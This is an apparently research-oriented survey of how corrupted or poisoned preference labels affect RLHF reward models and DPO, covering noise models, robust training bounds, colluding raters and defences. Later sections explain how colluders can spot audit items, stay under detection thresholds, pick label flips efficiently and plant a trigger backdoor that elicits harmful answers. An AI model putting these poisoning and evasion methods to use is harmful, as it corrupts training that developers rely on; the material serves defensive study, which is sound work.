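Misjudging the fraction of corrupted data, η, can do more harm than misjudging what the adversary sees. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) studies a learner that must decide which of two known distributions produced its data. Resisting a sample-adaptive adversary at rate η takes about as many examples as resisting an oblivious one at a slightly higher rate, such as 1.01η. But for some pairs of distributions, a small relative increase in η raises the required number of examples by a polynomial factor. For others, a test designed for a rate slightly below the true one does no better than guessing, even with unlimited data. Vallinayagam and colleagues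 constructed these pairs to demonstrate the problem, so a reward model need not be as sensitive. They also show that changes in η of order η² are harmless. At η = 3%, that is about 0.09 percentage points, or 90 comparisons out of 100,000.

### How much an adversary gains by choosing the positions

Blanc and colleagues cite two classical limits on accuracy for learners that always give the same prediction for the same input. The lowest error such a learner can guarantee is η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise, where η is the noise rate. These limits hold for any set of possible truths that meets mild conditions. At a noise rate of 3%, they are 3.1% and 6%.

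Both limits come from an adversary forcing a tie between correct and incorrect labels. Suppose 3.1% of all comparisons are of one kind, and the learner does not know in advance which answer honest people prefer in them. The honest raters correctly label about 3,000 comparisons of that kind among their 97,000. A malicious adversary replaces its 3,000 exposed examples with comparisons of the same kind and labels them incorrectly. The learner then sees about 3,000 labels for each answer, and if it guesses wrong, it errs on 3.1% of comparisons. A nasty adversary can force a tie on a kind that makes up 6% of the data, because it can flip 3,000 of the 6,000 labels.

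Malicious raters cannot force the first tie if their tasks are assigned at random. Only about 93 of the roughly 3,090 comparisons of that kind reach the six malicious raters, who cannot turn their other comparisons into more of that kind. The learner would see about 3,000 correct labels and at most 93 false ones, so malicious noise at 3% is too pessimistic a model for raters with randomly assigned tasks.

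Honest disagreement changes this only for near-ties. If the six raters always mark the better answer as worse, they reduce its share of the votes from p to 0.97p. This reverses the majority only if p is below 51.5%, which means a reward difference below about 0.06 under the Bradley-Terry formula. Canonne and colleagues mention recent progress on algorithms for Massart noise, a closely related model in which each label has its own chance of being false, up to a fixed limit. Random assignment gives less protection to a comparison that is labeled only once, because it has a 3% chance of going to a malicious rater and no honest labels to outvote the false one.

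A vendor with a budget of 300 flips can concentrate them on a single topic. If honest raters all agree, it can force a tie on a topic with 600 comparisons, which is 0.6% of the data. If the better answer normally wins 73.1% of the time, it can force a tie on a topic with about 1,300 comparisons, because honest raters already choose the worse answer in many of them. The six raters would receive only about 18 of the 600 comparisons, or 39 of the 1,300.

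The vendor can decide in advance, without reading the file, to reverse half the labels on the chosen topic, which is an oblivious plan. The vendor's main advantage over the raters is that it can reach every comparison on that topic. For label flips, a developer should therefore find out who can choose which labels are flipped before worrying about who can read the whole dataset.

The two limits also show which count of corruption is more useful. For six raters who falsify 300 labels, the nasty limit is 0.6% and the malicious limit is 3.1%. The nasty limit is lower if the raters falsify less than about 51.5% of their comparisons. To use the smaller count, the developer needs evidence about how often malicious raters lie, as with C and C∞.

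Neither limit is very informative about comparisons on which honest people disagree, because the theorems assume that every honest label is correct. If 27% of honest labels go against the majority and the developer counts them all as noise, the nasty limit exceeds 50%.

### Malicious and nasty noise for efficient algorithms

With unlimited computing time, a learner can reach an error proportional to η under either kind of noise by finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Blanc and colleagues ask whether the two noise models differ for polynomial-time algorithms.

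Malicious and nasty noise do not differ much if the algorithm has to work for every source of examples, which theorists call distribution-free learning. An efficient algorithm with error e under malicious noise can be converted into an efficient one with error at most 1.01 × (e(1 − η) + η) under nasty noise, where η is the noise rate. If e is at the malicious limit of 3.1%, this bound is about 6.1%, almost exactly the nasty limit.

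The proof treats a nasty replacement as a deletion followed by an addition. Deleting examples changes the source distribution, but a distribution-free algorithm works for the changed distribution too. The algorithm also withstands the additions, because it already tolerates malicious noise. This proves the result for an oblivious adversary that replaces examples, and Blanc and Valiant's subsampling theorem extends it to an adversary that sees the sample.

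If the algorithm has to work for only one known source, the gap between malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large. Blanc and colleagues show how to construct a problem for any chosen ratio. For a ratio of 100, an efficient algorithm can solve the problem at some rate of malicious noise, but no efficient algorithm can reach even 51% accuracy at one hundredth of that rate of nasty noise. The result assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

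In the constructed problem, the labels on some inputs encode a secret key, with many copies of each digit and very few 1s. The labels on the other inputs look random to anyone without the key. A nasty adversary changes all the 1s to 0s, which removes all information about the key. A malicious adversary cannot choose which examples to replace, so many honest copies survive and it can only add copies that contradict them. The learner detects the contradictions, treats those digits as missing, and recovers the key from the rest.

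Reward models are probably closer to the distribution-free case, because developers want them to work on prompts from many sources. Blanc and colleagues call their constructed problem artificial and do not settle when the gap stays small in natural problems. Their construction still shows that a guarantee against malicious noise on one fixed source of prompts does not necessarily protect a developer against a vendor.

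For a fixed source, the gap shrinks to a factor of two if the algorithm ignores contradictory examples, meaning that adding the same input twice with opposite labels doesn't change its output. If such an algorithm withstands malicious noise at rate η, some efficient algorithm withstands nasty noise at any rate below η/2. A malicious adversary needs two additions to imitate one nasty replacement, one to cancel the honest example and one to insert the false one. Blanc and colleagues prove that the factor of two is unavoidable, again assuming one-way functions exist.

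In the standard Bradley-Terry fit, two opposite labels on the same pair of answers pull the estimated reward difference towards zero instead of cancelling. A developer could delete such pairs of labels before fitting, but would lose information about how strongly people prefer an answer. With 731 honest labels for answer A and 269 for answer B, deletion would leave 462 for A and none for B, and the fit would push the reward difference towards infinity.

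### Training on a corrupted preference file

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to RLHF. The learner receives N trajectory pairs, each with a preference label, and collects no further data. An attacker inspects the clean dataset and changes the labels, trajectories or both in up to ηN entries.

They call this assumption Huber contamination, but the name is misleading because the theorem protects against a stronger attacker than Huber's model allows. In Huber's model, a share η of the examples comes from a source that the adversary fixes in advance, without seeing the sample. An attacker who inspects the dataset and picks which entries to corrupt fits strong contamination as Canonne and colleagues define it, or nasty noise with a fixed number of changes. The theorem covers a vendor who edits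 the file, as well as the six raters at η = 0.3% if they falsify 300 labels.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, keep the same attacker but call it strong contamination.

The method of Mandal and colleagues has three stages:

1. Estimate the rewards with a trimmed fit. The algorithm fits a reward model, keeps the share 1 − η of labels that this model makes most probable, refits on those, and repeats until the fit stops improving noticeably.
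2. Build a set of reward models that are compatible with the estimate and its possible error.
3. Choose a policy that performs well even under the least favourable reward model in the set. An existing or new method for corruption-robust reinforcement learning does most of this work.

With η = 0.3%, the trimmed fit discards 0.3% of its labels, but these may not be the false ones. If every pair of answers has a reward difference of 1, 27% of honest labels are as improbable under the model as a falsified one. Trimming mainly limits the damage from false labels, because those that contradict the model most strongly are among the first it discards. The developer has to supply η, so this method also needs a budget before training starts.

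The final loss is the difference in value between the learned policy and a target policy. Coverage, meaning how well the dataset represents the behaviour that matters, determines how this loss depends on η. Uniform coverage requires the comparisons to vary in every direction of the feature space, and the other two conditions are weaker. The table gives only the factor that depends on η.

| Coverage condition | Factor in the loss | At η = 3% | At η = 0.3% |
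|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | η × exp(√ln(1/η)) | 0.20 | 0.033 |
| Bounded generalized coverage ratio | √η | 0.17 | 0.055 |
| Low relative condition number | η^(1/4) | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Mandal and colleagues summarize the first rate as nearly proportional to η. This is accurate for very small η, but the factor is larger than √η when η is above about 1.8%. Reducing corruption from 3% to 0.3% shrinks the first factor about sixfold, the second about threefold, and the third by less than half.

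The weaker coverage conditions also require different amounts of computation. For the fourth-root bound, the algorithm calls an existing robust method that returns only a policy and an estimate of its value, so it needs many such estimates to determine how to adjust the reward model. With ten features, one step per trajectory and η = 0.3%, it makes on the order of 10¹² calls. For the √η bound, Mandal and colleagues designed a method that also returns an approximate gradient, which greatly reduces the number of calls.

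Nika and colleagues study several agents, each with its own preference labels. The learner looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour. They prove a bound nearly proportional to η under uniform coverage. If the data cover only an equilibrium and the ways a single agent can depart from it, the bound is proportional to √η. The algorithms that achieve these two bounds would take far too long to run. A third algorithm runs much faster and keeps the √η rate, but it finds a looser kind of equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate their choices.

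More data does not remove the corruption term from these bounds. In Nika and colleagues' bounds, the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, but the term with η stays the same if the share of false labels does not change. The guarantee therefore cannot fall below that term.

The other factors can make the guarantee useless even when η is small. Under a bounded generalized coverage ratio, Mandal and colleagues' bound on the loss grows with √η × d^1.5, where d is the number of features. This is multiplied by a coverage constant and by the inverse of the preference curve's smallest slope, which is at least 4 for the Bradley-Terry formula. With ten features, one step, a coverage constant of 1 and η = 0.3%, the bound is about 6.9, ignoring other constants, which is more than the largest possible loss under the same assumptions, about 6.3.

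Under uniform coverage, the bound divides the corruption factor by a constant ξ, which measures how much the comparisons vary in the least represented direction. Suppose a feature differs between the two answers in only 0.6% of comparisons, and by 1 each time. Then ξ is at most 0.006. If an attacker falsifies a fraction η = 0.3% of the labels, η/ξ is at least 0.5. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, this corresponds to 300 false labels among the 600 on a topic, which is enough for a vendor to force a tie. A developer who wants the theorem's guarantee to cover a rare topic therefore needs to collect more honest comparisons on it.

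## Setting the corruption budget when raters collude

Raters collude when they share information or follow a common plan. Whether they collude is independent of what they know when they act. The six raters in the running example are colluding but oblivious if they agree on their rule about a company in advance. A lone rater can also be action-adaptive without colluding with anyone.

The theorems so far allow for collusion because they assume a single adversary controls every false label. Six raters who falsify 50 labels each produce the same falsified-label count, C = 300, as one rater who falsifies 300. A developer who suspects collusion can therefore use the same theorem, but may have to set a larger budget because collusion makes some of the checks that would justify a small one ineffective.

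### What raters gain by pooling

Colluding raters can direct all their false labels toward one aim. Suppose spot checks limit each malicious rater to 50 false labels, so that six raters have a corruption budget C of 300 whether or not they collude. If each has a different aim, only 50 labels support each aim, whereas six colluders can use all 300 for the same one. A bound stated in terms of C is equally high for both groups, so it is more pessimistic than necessary for raters who don't coordinate.

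Colluding raters together also see more of the dataset than a lone rater does. If a topic comes up in one of every 1,000 prompts, a rater with 500 tasks has a 61% chance of never seeing it, while the chance that all six miss it is 5%. Colluders can therefore prepare for rare topics that most lone raters would never see.

Colluders who compare notes can also identify planted audit items. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of audit items per worker should be the square root of the number of labels the worker provides, which is about 22 for 500 labels. It also warns that workers notice and flag audit items that repeat because the pool is small. If the developer draws each rater's 22 items from a pool of 50, about 41 of the 50 will go to at least two of the six colluders. If each ordinary comparison goes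 to only one rater, the colluders can tell that any item two of them received is an audit item. With a pool of 5,000, they would find only one or two repeats.

Even with a large pool, audits can miss a rater who sabotages only the tasks that concern a chosen target. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that audit items should have a highly certain answer and look like ordinary tasks. Such items can catch a paid rater who clicks at random to save effort, but a selective saboteur answers them honestly unless they concern the target.

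### Outvoting the honest raters

A developer can also collect several labels for each comparison and keep the majority. Suppose the 200 raters still supply 100,000 labels, but three raters label each comparison, so the labels cover 33,333 comparisons. If the platform picks the three at random, the chance that at least two of them belong to the malicious six is

(15 × 194 + 20) / 1,313,400 = 0.22%

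The numerator counts the trios with two or three malicious raters, and the denominator counts all possible trios. If 3% of the raters in a very large pool are malicious, the chance that a trio has a malicious majority is 0.26%. The six malicious raters would control about 74 comparisons. With five raters per comparison, they would control about 3 of 20,000.

If raters can choose their tasks, two colluders can take the same comparison and control it. Working in three pairs, the six can control 1,500 comparisons, or 4.5% of the total. This is 20 times as many as under random assignment, and more than the 3% of labels they could falsify if each comparison had only one rater.

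These figures assume that honest raters always agree, so a lone false vote is always outvoted. If honest raters prefer the better answer only 73.1% of the time, a majority of three honest raters picks the worse one in 17.8% of cases. Replacing one of them with a malicious rater who always picks the worse answer raises that to 46.6%. Under random assignment, 8.6% of comparisons get exactly one malicious rater, so lone false votes flip far more majorities than colluding pairs do.

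The table gives the number of results that change when the six raters always mark the better answer as worse. A developer who trains on majority labels can use it to set the corruption budget C.

| Collection method | Honest raters always agree | Better answer normally wins 73.1% |
|---|---|---|
| One label per comparison | 3,000 of 100,000 (3%) | 2,190 of 100,000 (2.2%) |
| Majority of three, random assignment | 74 of 33,333 (0.2%) | 880 of 33,333 (2.6%) |
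| Majority of three, raters choose tasks | 1,500 of 33,333 (4.5%) | 1,230 of 33,333 (3.7%) |

Majority voting thus removes most of the corruption from clear-cut comparisons but none of it from contested ones, although it still reduces honest error there. The votes also don't show who lied, because a malicious vote would look the same as honest disagreement or a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, notes that a 2–1 split among three annotators could reflect a real difference in standards or one annotator misreading the post.

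### Treating each rater's labels as a batch

A developer who records which rater gave each label can look for raters whose labels are unusual as a set. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) studies a learner that receives one batch of k observations from each source and estimates how often each outcome occurs. A fraction ε of the sources is malicious. These sources can collude fully and may write their batches after seeing all the honest ones. In RLHF, a batch would be one rater's labels, and an outcome might be that the rater picked the longer answer.

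If the learner pools all the labels, the malicious raters can shift the estimated frequency of an outcome by up to about ε, or 3 percentage points in the running example. Keeping the batches separate can reduce the error to the order of ε/√k. The reason is easiest to see when honest raters pick the longer answer half the time:

1. An honest rater with 500 labels picks the longer answer 250 times on average, with a standard deviation of 11, or 2.2 percentage points. For k labels, the standard deviation is 1/(2√k).
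2. A malicious rater who never picks the longer answer is 22 standard deviations from the average, so the learner can discard that batch.
3. To pass as honest, the rater has to stay within about two standard deviations, which is 1/√k, or 4.5 percentage points.
4. Malicious raters supply a share ε of the labels, so together they shift the average by about ε/√k = 0.03/22.4, or 0.13 percentage points.

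The full proof compares the distribution of counts across raters, because batches that each look normal can still be suspicious together. Malicious raters can change that distribution by at most about ε. If the true frequency changed by a small amount a, the distribution of honest counts would change by about a√k. The adversary can therefore disguise the change only if a√k is no larger than about ε.

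The lower bound follows from the same comparison. Qiao and Valiant construct two frequencies that differ by ε/√(2k) and show that malicious batches can make them look identical, even to a learner with infinitely many raters. The learner's error on one of them must therefore be at least half the difference, or 0.05 percentage points in the running example. This is smaller than the ordinary sampling error in 100,000 honest labels, which is about 0.16 points.

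The figure of 0.13 points leaves out constants, and the proven guarantees are much weaker. Qiao and Valiant prove their upper bound only for ε below 1/900, which excludes 3%. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives an efficient algorithm for ε up to 40%, but its error bound has an extra factor of √ln(1/ε), which is 1.9 here, and a constant of 100. With 500 labels per rater, it guarantees an error of at most 12.6 percentage points, which is worse than pooling. The guarantee would beat pooling only with more than about 8,800 labels per rater and enough raters.

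The algorithm does much better in simulations. When 40% of the batches were malicious and each batch had 1,000 observations, it came close to an oracle that used only the honest batches. Jain and Orlitsky tried attacks of varying strength and found that moderate ones did the most harm, because the algorithm easily removed batches far from the honest average and batches close to it had little effect.

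It searches for a set of outcomes on which the batches vary more than chance would explain, then deletes batches that deviate on that set. This could expose the six raters' rule about a company. Each rater sees about 50 pairs in which one answer praises the company. If honest people pick the praising answer 73.1% of the time, an honest rater rejects it about 13 times, with a standard deviation of 3.6. A rater who reverses all 50 labels rejects it about 37 times, more than six standard deviations above the honest average. To stay within two standard deviations, each of the six could falsify only about 7 labels, which would reduce C from 300 to about 43.

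### When the batch argument fails

This works only if honest raters largely agree. Qiao and Valiant allow each honest rater's frequencies to differ from the target by up to η, which adds a term of order η to the error. If η is 5 percentage points, this term is 37 times as large as the 0.13 points from malicious raters. Disagreement also makes colluders harder to detect. If honest raters' underlying frequencies have a standard deviation of 5 points, the six colluders can each deviate by about 11 points without standing out, which shifts the average by 0.33 points instead of 0.13.

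Real raters may disagree more than this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports experiments on two datasets of human judgements, PRISM and PluriHarms. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. A filter aimed at colluders could therefore change a model considerably even if every rater were honest.

Raters must also receive comparable tasks. If a vendor sends medical prompts to doctors and coding prompts to programmers, honest raters' labels will differ because their tasks do. Random assignment avoids this problem, but letting raters choose their tasks can cause it. The theorems also require honest batches to arrive unaltered. They cover colluders who know every honest label, but not a vendor who edits honest raters' labels, because every batch would then be malicious. A person with several accounts, like the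 account traders described earlier, counts toward the budget once for each account.

Estimating how often an outcome occurs is also easier than fitting a reward model. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) extends the batch approach to classification and mentions users who intentionally bias their feedback as an application. For a linear rule with ten features and 500 labels per rater, its general theorem needs on the order of 100,000 raters at ε = 3%, and it doesn't provide an efficient algorithm for such rules. With 200 raters, the batch argument is more useful for finding suspicious groups than for guaranteeing a reward model's quality.

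### When most raters may be malicious

If colluders outnumber honest raters, their behaviour becomes the norm, and filtering out unusual batches removes the honest raters' data. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows that a manager can still recover good data by checking a few items personally. In its model, raters score the quality of individual items between 0 and 1. A share α of the raters is reliable, and the rest may collude, knowing how the reliable ones behave. The manager wants to select a share β of the items whose average quality is within a tolerance t of the average for the best set of that size.

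The method has four stages:

1. Assign items to raters at random and collect the ratings.
2. Estimate which items each rater would place in the top share β, using patterns across all raters to fill in missing ratings. Reliable raters agree, so their estimated lists are similar.
3. Have the manager rate a random sample of items, and keep the share α of lists that best match those ratings.
4. Combine these lists into one selection.

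The manager's ratings are essential when fewer than half of the raters are reliable. Without them, colluders could copy the honest pattern of ratings with the items shuffled, and the data wouldn't show which pattern was genuine. The manager rates items after the raters have finished, so the colluders can't adapt to those ratings.

With equal numbers of raters and items, the work required is of order

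- **each rater:** 1/(βα³t⁴) ratings
- **the manager:** ln(1/(αβt))/(βt²) ratings

Neither the number of ratings the manager needs nor the number each rater must provide grows with the size of the dataset. If only a quarter of the raters are reliable, half of the items count as good and the tolerance is 0.1, the manager needs about 880 ratings, ignoring constants. Steinhardt and colleagues show that this is close to the minimum when α is no larger than β. Each rater must provide about 1.3 million ratings, which is much less practical. Even if 97% of the raters are reliable, each must provide about 22,000. This requirement also grows with the number of items per rater, which is 500 in the running example, so the theorem guarantees nothing there.

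The reliable raters must make independent errors and roughly share the manager's ranking. If they match the manager's yes-or-no judgements only 60% of the time, the guaranteed tolerance grows from t to 6t. The result does not protect against a manager whose judgement is poor.

### Colluders who cannot see honest answers

Other methods assume that colluders know less. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) assumes that adversaries see the items and may coordinate, but do not see how honest annotators answered. This matches the access of most paid raters, but not that of a vendor or platform operator. The method computes how often each pair of annotators agrees and uses the pattern of agreement to divide the annotators into two groups. It needs either an honest majority or one trusted annotator to tell which group is honest.

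Traganitis and Giannakis tested the method on colluders who all gave the same wrong answer to a chosen share of items. It detected them almost perfectly when they told the truth on the remaining items. But when they corrupted only a small share and imitated ordinary annotators' errors on the rest, it put everyone in one group and detected no colluders. The six raters in the running example, who lie in a tenth of their comparisons, resemble the colluders it missed.

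*Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) also estimates reliability from agreement between raters, but discards the most extreme values at each step of the calculation. If tasks are assigned randomly, the method works when up to about 1/(2 ln ln n) of the n raters are adversaries. This is about 30% for 200 raters and still 16% for ten billion, although the theorem applies to large n. The most damaging colluders in the paper's experiments were wrong more than half the time, gave answers that depended heavily on each other's, and shared tasks with many other raters.

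Identical answers can also cause a filter to discard honest raters' answers. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) took 100 evaluation scores for a language model and replaced up to half of them with one inflated score. When half were replaced, a robust filter kept all 50 false scores and only ten honest ones, which raised the malicious share from 50% to 83.3%. The false scores agreed perfectly while the honest ones varied, so agreement alone was a poor sign of honesty. The same would happen if one person submitted all 50 false scores from separate accounts.

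*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) tries to use false labels instead of discarding them. Its method learns a trust value for each rater together with the reward model, and reverses the labels of anyone who consistently disagrees with the model. Reliable raters must outnumber adversarial ones for this to work. A rater who lies in only a tenth of comparisons would still agree with the model more often than not, so the method would probably trust that rater.

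| Source | What colluders may know | Share of malicious raters tolerated | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and Valiant | all honest labels | below 0.11% | comparable tasks and broad agreement |
| Jain and Orlitsky (2019) | all honest labels | up to 40% | comparable tasks and broad agreement |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | honest raters' behaviour and earlier ratings | more than half | random assignment and the manager's own ratings |
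| Traganitis and Giannakis | the items | less than half, or more with a trusted annotator | an honest majority or one trusted annotator |

### Raters who want a different model

A rater may also misreport to make the model suit their own preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives each rater a separate reward function and judges a policy by the average reward over all raters.

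In one of their examples, two raters each care about a different feature of an answer. Answer A scores 1/2 on both features, while answer B scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. If both raters are honest, the learner picks A, and each rater gets a reward of 1/2. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature, this cancels the other rater's preference and the learner picks B. The first rater's reward rises to 3/4 and the second's falls to 0.

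Ordinary RLHF can reward this kind of misreporting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that when raters' preferences differ for reasons hidden from the learner, pooling their labels resembles a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option credit for each rival it beats. A rater can help a favourite answer by ranking its closest rival below answers the rater likes less than that rival.

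A method is strategyproof if no rater can get an outcome they prefer by labelling dishonestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that every strategyproof RLHF method has a worst-case loss of at least (k−1)/k, where k is now the number of raters. With 200 raters the loss is at least 0.995, so the method can guarantee at most 1/200 of the best achievable average reward.

The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Suppose the learner always follows one of the k raters, who values answer A at 1 and answer B at slightly less, while everyone else values A at 0 and B at 1. The learner picks A, with an average reward of 1/k, although B would give almost 1. A rule limited to two fixed options fails when both are worthless to everyone. These are extreme cases,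 and following one rater loses no reward if all raters want the same thing.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the lower bound by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently. Their method estimates every rater's reward weights separately, takes the median for each feature, and chooses a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. One rater can move an average as far as they like by exaggerating, but has much less influence on a median. The gain from lying is of order √(d/n) for d features and n labels per rater, times a constant that depends on how well the labels cover possible policies.

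With ten features and 500 labels per rater, √(d/n) is 0.14. The bound on the policy's loss is much worse because it includes k√(d/n), which is 28 for 200 raters before constants. The guarantee also applies to one rater who lies while the others' reports stay fixed, so it doesn't directly cover a colluding group.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) sets aside the problem of estimating preferences and identifies two strategyproof methods for raters with linear rewards. The first follows one randomly chosen rater, so six colluders among 200 have a 3% chance of deciding everything. The second holds a separate vote on each query and counts only which answer each rater prefers, so raters gain nothing by exaggerating. But because it ignores how strongly raters feel, a narrow majority with a slight preference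 can outvote a minority that cares a great deal.

Strategyproofness does little against sabotage. It gives strategic raters a reason to be honest, because honesty gets them the best result by their own preferences, but it gives no such reason to someone who wants the model to fail. If a company paid the six raters to promote it, a strategyproof method might remove their reason to exaggerate, but they could still report a preference for the company on every relevant comparison. The developer would then have to decide whether to count that preference.

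A corruption bound allows malicious raters to behave in any way, but it requires a limit on how much they falsify. If all 200 raters misreport strategically, C could approach 100,000, and no corruption bound would be informative. Strategyproofness can still apply in that case, but it assumes that each rater pursues a preference about the final model.

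## Testing how much extra knowledge helps an attacker

The theorems in the earlier sections bound the worst damage a given kind of adversary can do. Experiments can show how much a particular attack improves when the attacker knows more. A clean comparison would let two attackers falsify the same number of labels from the same pool but give only one extra information. Few experiments do this, and most also give the better-informed attacker extra powers, such as writing the answers, so part of its advantage comes from those powers.

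### A case where the learner's state is irrelevant

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study an attacker who flips labels in a finished dataset before a developer trains on it with DPO. The attacker wants training to produce a target policy with as few flips as possible. The policy is log-linear, meaning the probability of an answer is proportional to exp(θ · ψ), where ψ is a fixed list of the answer's features and θ is the weights that training adjusts.

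The effect of one flip on the gradient of the training loss follows in four steps:

1. Let Δψ be the features of the honestly preferred answer minus those of the other answer. Let p be the probability that the current policy gives to the honest label under the Bradley-Terry formula.
2. The honest label adds −β(1 − p)Δψ to the gradient, where β is DPO's penalty strength.
3. The flipped label adds βpΔψ instead.
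4. The difference is βpΔψ + β(1 − p)Δψ = βΔψ.

The current weights enter only through p, which cancels in the difference between the honest and false updates. If p is 0.9, the honest label would push the weights along Δψ with strength 0.1β, and the false label pushes them the opposite way with strength 0.9β. If p is 0.6, the strengths are 0.4β and 0.6β. In both cases, the false label changes the update by a total of β.

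Training ends where the gradient is zero, so the attacker can compute the gradient of the honest data at the target weights and look for label flips that together cancel it. This requires the features, the honest labels, the training settings and a target. All of these exist before training starts, so the attacker would gain nothing by watching the learner's progress.

The earlier example of 1,000 honest labels, with 731 for answer A and 269 for answer B, fits this model if a single feature differs by 1 between the answers. Suppose β = 1, there is no other penalty, and the starting model is indifferent between the two answers. To reduce the reward gap from 1 to 0.54, an attacker must make the model predict that A wins 63.1% of the time. The honest gradient at that point is 269 × 0.631 − 731 × 0.369 = −100. Flipping a label that favours A adds 1 to the gradient, so the attacker needs 100 flips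 to bring it to zero.

Yang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of flips. They assume that no feature list has a length above 1, so Δψ has a length of at most 2 and one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. The attacker then needs at least

(‖g‖ − ε) / (2β)

flips, where ‖g‖ is the length of the honest gradient at the target and ε is how much of it the attacker can leave uncancelled. In the example, the bound is 50, half the true number, because Δψ has a length of 1. No amount of extra knowledge gets an attacker below this bound.

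Six raters who see 3% of the data can only estimate the honest gradient. They don't need it if they just want to push the model as far as they can in one direction. They can flip whichever of their own labels would have pushed it hardest the other way. They still need to know the features, and Yang and colleagues assume the attacker knows them.

Finding the smallest set of flips can take far too long in general, so Yang and colleagues propose two approximate methods. They tested both on 50 comparisons from a public dataset, with features from a small frozen language model. Both methods found all seven flips of a planted attack, which changed as many as 14% of the comparisons, and the faster method took about a ten-thousandth of a second. After retraining, the policy was 0.224 away from the honest policy and only 0.012 away from the target. However, a solution had to exist because the experimenters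 chose the seven flips first and used the resulting policy as the target. The test shows that an attacker can find the right flips in a small dataset, but not how many flips a harmful target would take.

### Why the result does not carry over to language models

A language model learns its own features, so the shift from a flip is β times the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, both of which depend on the current weights. Yang and colleagues list three consequences. First, the attacker has to run a separate calculation through the network for every comparison. Second, cancelling the gradient at the target no longer guarantees that training ends there, because the loss can have many points with zero gradient. Third, a nearly cancelled gradient no longer guarantees a policy close to the target. An attacker who knows where training starts and what path it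 takes might therefore do better than one who knows only the data.

If the developer trains only the last layer of a separate reward model, on fixed features, the shift is again independent of the weights. The result then covers the reward model but not the policy, which also depends on the later reinforcement learning.

### A defence from the same theorem

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026) uses the theorem to build a defence for the developer. Its Trim-K method scores each comparison's impact as β times the length of Δψ, then deletes the K highest-scoring comparisons before training. Flipping a label reverses Δψ without changing its length, so the developer can compute the scores even if some labels are already false. Soft-Trim-K reduces the weight of high-scoring comparisons instead of deleting them. Both methods need a budget in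 advance, as does the uncertainty weighting for online comparisons.

Suppose β is 0.1 and Δψ has a length of 2 in 300 of the 100,000 comparisons and 0.5 in the rest. Without a defence, 300 flips can shift the average gradient by up to 0.0006. After Trim-K deletes the 300 high-impact comparisons, 300 flips among the others can shift it by at most 0.00015. But deleting honest comparisons also shifts the gradient, by up to 0.00075 according to the paper's general formula. The total guaranteed bound with Trim-K is then 0.0009, which is worse than the 0.0006 without a defence.

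This holds beyond the example, because the general formula always gives a larger figure than the undefended worst case. Trim-K can reduce the worst-case shift only if the model would learn roughly the same thing from the deleted comparisons as from the others, which the developer can't check without clean labels. According to the paper, its theorem doesn't rank defences, and trimming helps most when the false labels are concentrated on high-impact comparisons.

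### Choosing which comparisons to poison

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) measured how much an attacker gains by choosing comparisons carefully. The study used 42,537 comparisons about harmlessness and three models with about 7 billion parameters each. In the main experiment, the attacker adds a fixed string, called a trigger, to some prompts and flips their labels, so that the trained model gives harmful answers whenever the trigger appears.

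The uninformed attacker picks comparisons at random. The informed attacker first trains its own copy of the model on the honest data, then picks the comparisons where this copy agrees most strongly with the honest label. This attacker needs the starting model and the whole dataset but does not watch the real training run.

The table shows GPT-4's average harmfulness rating, from 1 to 5, of Llama 2 7B's answers after five passes through the data.

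| Share of data poisoned | Random choice | Informed choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

The informed attacker did about as much harm with 0.5% or 1% of the data as the random attacker did with 4%, so the extra knowledge reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of four to eight. At 0.1%, or about 43 comparisons, the extra knowledge made no difference. The ratings are noisy, since random poisoning appears less harmful at 5% than at 4%. The informed attacker also did more harm at every rate from 0.5% upwards by a second measure, based on a reward model trained on honest data.

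A paid rater who labels other people's prompts can't add a trigger to them. When the attacker could only flip labels, using knowledge to choose which 25% to flip had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. So knowledge halved the number of labels needed, but 25% is still far more than six of 200 raters could falsify.

In the log-linear model, the agreement score measures how far Δψ points in the direction that honest training moved the weights. Flipping the comparisons with the highest scores therefore undoes as much of the honest training as possible, which may explain why informed choice works.

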